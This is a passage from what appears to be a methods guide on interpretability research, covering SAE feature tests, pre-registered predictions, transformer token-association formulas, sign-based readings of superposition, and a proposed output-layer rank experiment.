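Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar features. In training, one feature appeared with only half of the others, and in the test it appeared with the other half. With up to 500 features, a classifier using the classical method's output was right 92 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for a linear probe on the raw activations. With many more features, the linear probe did better.

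On text classification with Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the methods' average accuracies differed by at most about 1.2 percentage points. Those tests didn't hold out any combinations, so they can't show whether the same failure occurs in language models. Still, SAEs fitted to language models are often trained to find tens of thousands of features, and the earlier estimates of n and E came from such SAEs. Passing a test with a few hundred synthetic features is weak evidence that a method works at that scale.

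### Step 5: write the number down first

A toy model with enough adjustable settings can be made to match almost any curve after the fact, so it is safer to calculate the toy's prediction and choose a tolerance before measuring. A result outside the tolerance counts against the toy. Adjusting the toy to restore the match produces a new prediction, which needs to be tested on new data. X fixed its protocol before the final 15 runs but added a comparison with the untrained network afterwards, and that comparison changed the interpretation of the easy version.

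Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, show how specific a prediction can be, even for next-token training on real text. They study a transformer with attention but no feedforward layers, whose hidden vector has one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. If the weights start near zero, then after s steps at learning rate η the output matrix is approximately sηB, where

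Bᵢⱼ = P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/V

Here P(i) is the frequency of word i, P(j|i) is how often word j directly follows it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose "red" makes up 1 per cent of a text with 3,000 distinct words, and "truck" follows it 5 per cent of the time. The entry is 0.01 × 0.05 − 0.01/3,000, or about 0.0005. After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the predicted weight from "red" to "truck" is about 0.000012. Similar formulas for the value and attention matrices also use counts of which words appear earlier in the context.

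Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on children's stories. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998 during 100 passes through the data. The theorem covers only about the first five steps at these settings, so the match lasted far longer than the proof guarantees. At ten times that learning rate, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for guessing evenly among 3,000 words. But cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so this test wouldn't detect a prediction that was off by a constant factor.

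Pythia-1.4B has feedforward layers and a narrower hidden vector, so Im and colleagues could compare only the pattern of relations between tokens. Agreement was strong in almost every layer early in training, then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The comparison stops after 512 of 143,000 training steps.

The weights also overlap for words that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad", even when the model has one dimension per word and therefore enough space to keep them separate.

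### Step 6: ask what a rival picture predicts

An observation isn't evidence for one account over another if both predict it. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, propose reading a transformer one dimension at a time and keeping only the sign of each number. On their account, a concept is a set of dimensions whose signs agree across related tokens, so there is no need to search for a special direction.

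Nalagatla and colleagues also tested this apparent rival to superposition on the toy autoencoder, where superposition is certain. They compared signs with projection, which measures the hidden vector along a feature's direction.

| Features and width | Features stored | Found from signs | Found by projection | Information one sign gives about another (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.071 |
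| 40 in 5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.052 |
| 100 in 5 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 0.043 |
| 100 in 20 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 0.006 |
| 200 in 20 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 0.006 |

The standard for "found" is lenient, requiring only a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, reading signs worked as well as projection in every network. Successful sign reading in a transformer therefore doesn't refute superposition, and Nalagatla and colleagues agree.

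They still suspect that transformers are much less crowded than the toy, partly because knowing the sign of one dimension in a transformer gives less than 0.006 bits of information about the sign of another. But the toys of width 20 come close to that figure while storing more than two features per dimension, so it doesn't show whether transformers are less crowded either.

Another reason is the number of available sign patterns, which is 3ᴰ − 1 for D dimensions if a concept may use any subset of them. But this count doesn't measure how many patterns can be in use at once, because two active concepts may need opposite signs in the same dimension.

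A feature's strength would be harder to read than its presence. When Nalagatla and colleagues kept the signs in the toy model but discarded the individual magnitudes, the reconstruction retained 63 to 70 per cent of its original explained variance at width 5 and 44 to 56 per cent at width 20.

### One claim from start to finish

One claim is that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its width because the unembedding rows of different tokens overlap. The fitted exponent of 0.91 is direct evidence about how fast the loss falls, but not about whether the overlap causes it.

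Earlier sections applied steps 2 and 3 to this claim. The exponent can stay the same when the loss is changed to cross-entropy. The comparison with random directions rules out the squared overlaps as evidence, but the fall in loss could still be evidence. The main remaining doubt is about depth, which usually grows with width.

An experiment could remove that doubt by keeping the transformer layers the same and varying only the rank of the output layer, as Godey and Artzi did with ranks from 32 to 4,096. Only one token is correct at a time, so with 50,000 tokens the critical-width formula gives about 11 dimensions. That figure is rough because the formula assumes many active features, but it is well below 32, so no threshold should appear in that range or when the vocabulary grows.

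One can make the numerical prediction without knowing the loss that would remain at unlimited width. If the loss is C/mᵃ plus that constant, with m now standing for the rank, the constant cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, and each doubling of m lowers the loss by 2⁻ᵃ times as much as the previous doubling.

| Account | Each drop in loss, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|
| All tokens share the space and interfere | 0.50 |
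| The exponent of 0.91 fitted to existing models | 0.53 |
| The rarest tokens get no direction | about 1 |

The bottom row assumes that a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so each doubling recovers tokens with about the same total frequency. Telling 0.50 from 1 should be easy, but telling it from 0.53 would require measuring each drop to within a few per cent. If each drop were much less than half the previous one, most of the width-dependent loss would have to come from inside the transformer rather than from the output layer.

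A ratio of 0.50 would support the exponent but would not rule out another explanation, the slower learning that Godey and Artzi attribute to a narrow output layer. Slower learning alone could raise the loss at low rank if training stopped early. To test this, researchers could train each model until its loss levels off, and separately fit narrow output layers to a single model that has already finished training. If the ratio is close to 0.50 in both tests, slow learning is an unlikely explanation. If the ratio is close to 0.50 only when the whole model is trained with the narrow layer, slow learning is the better explanation.
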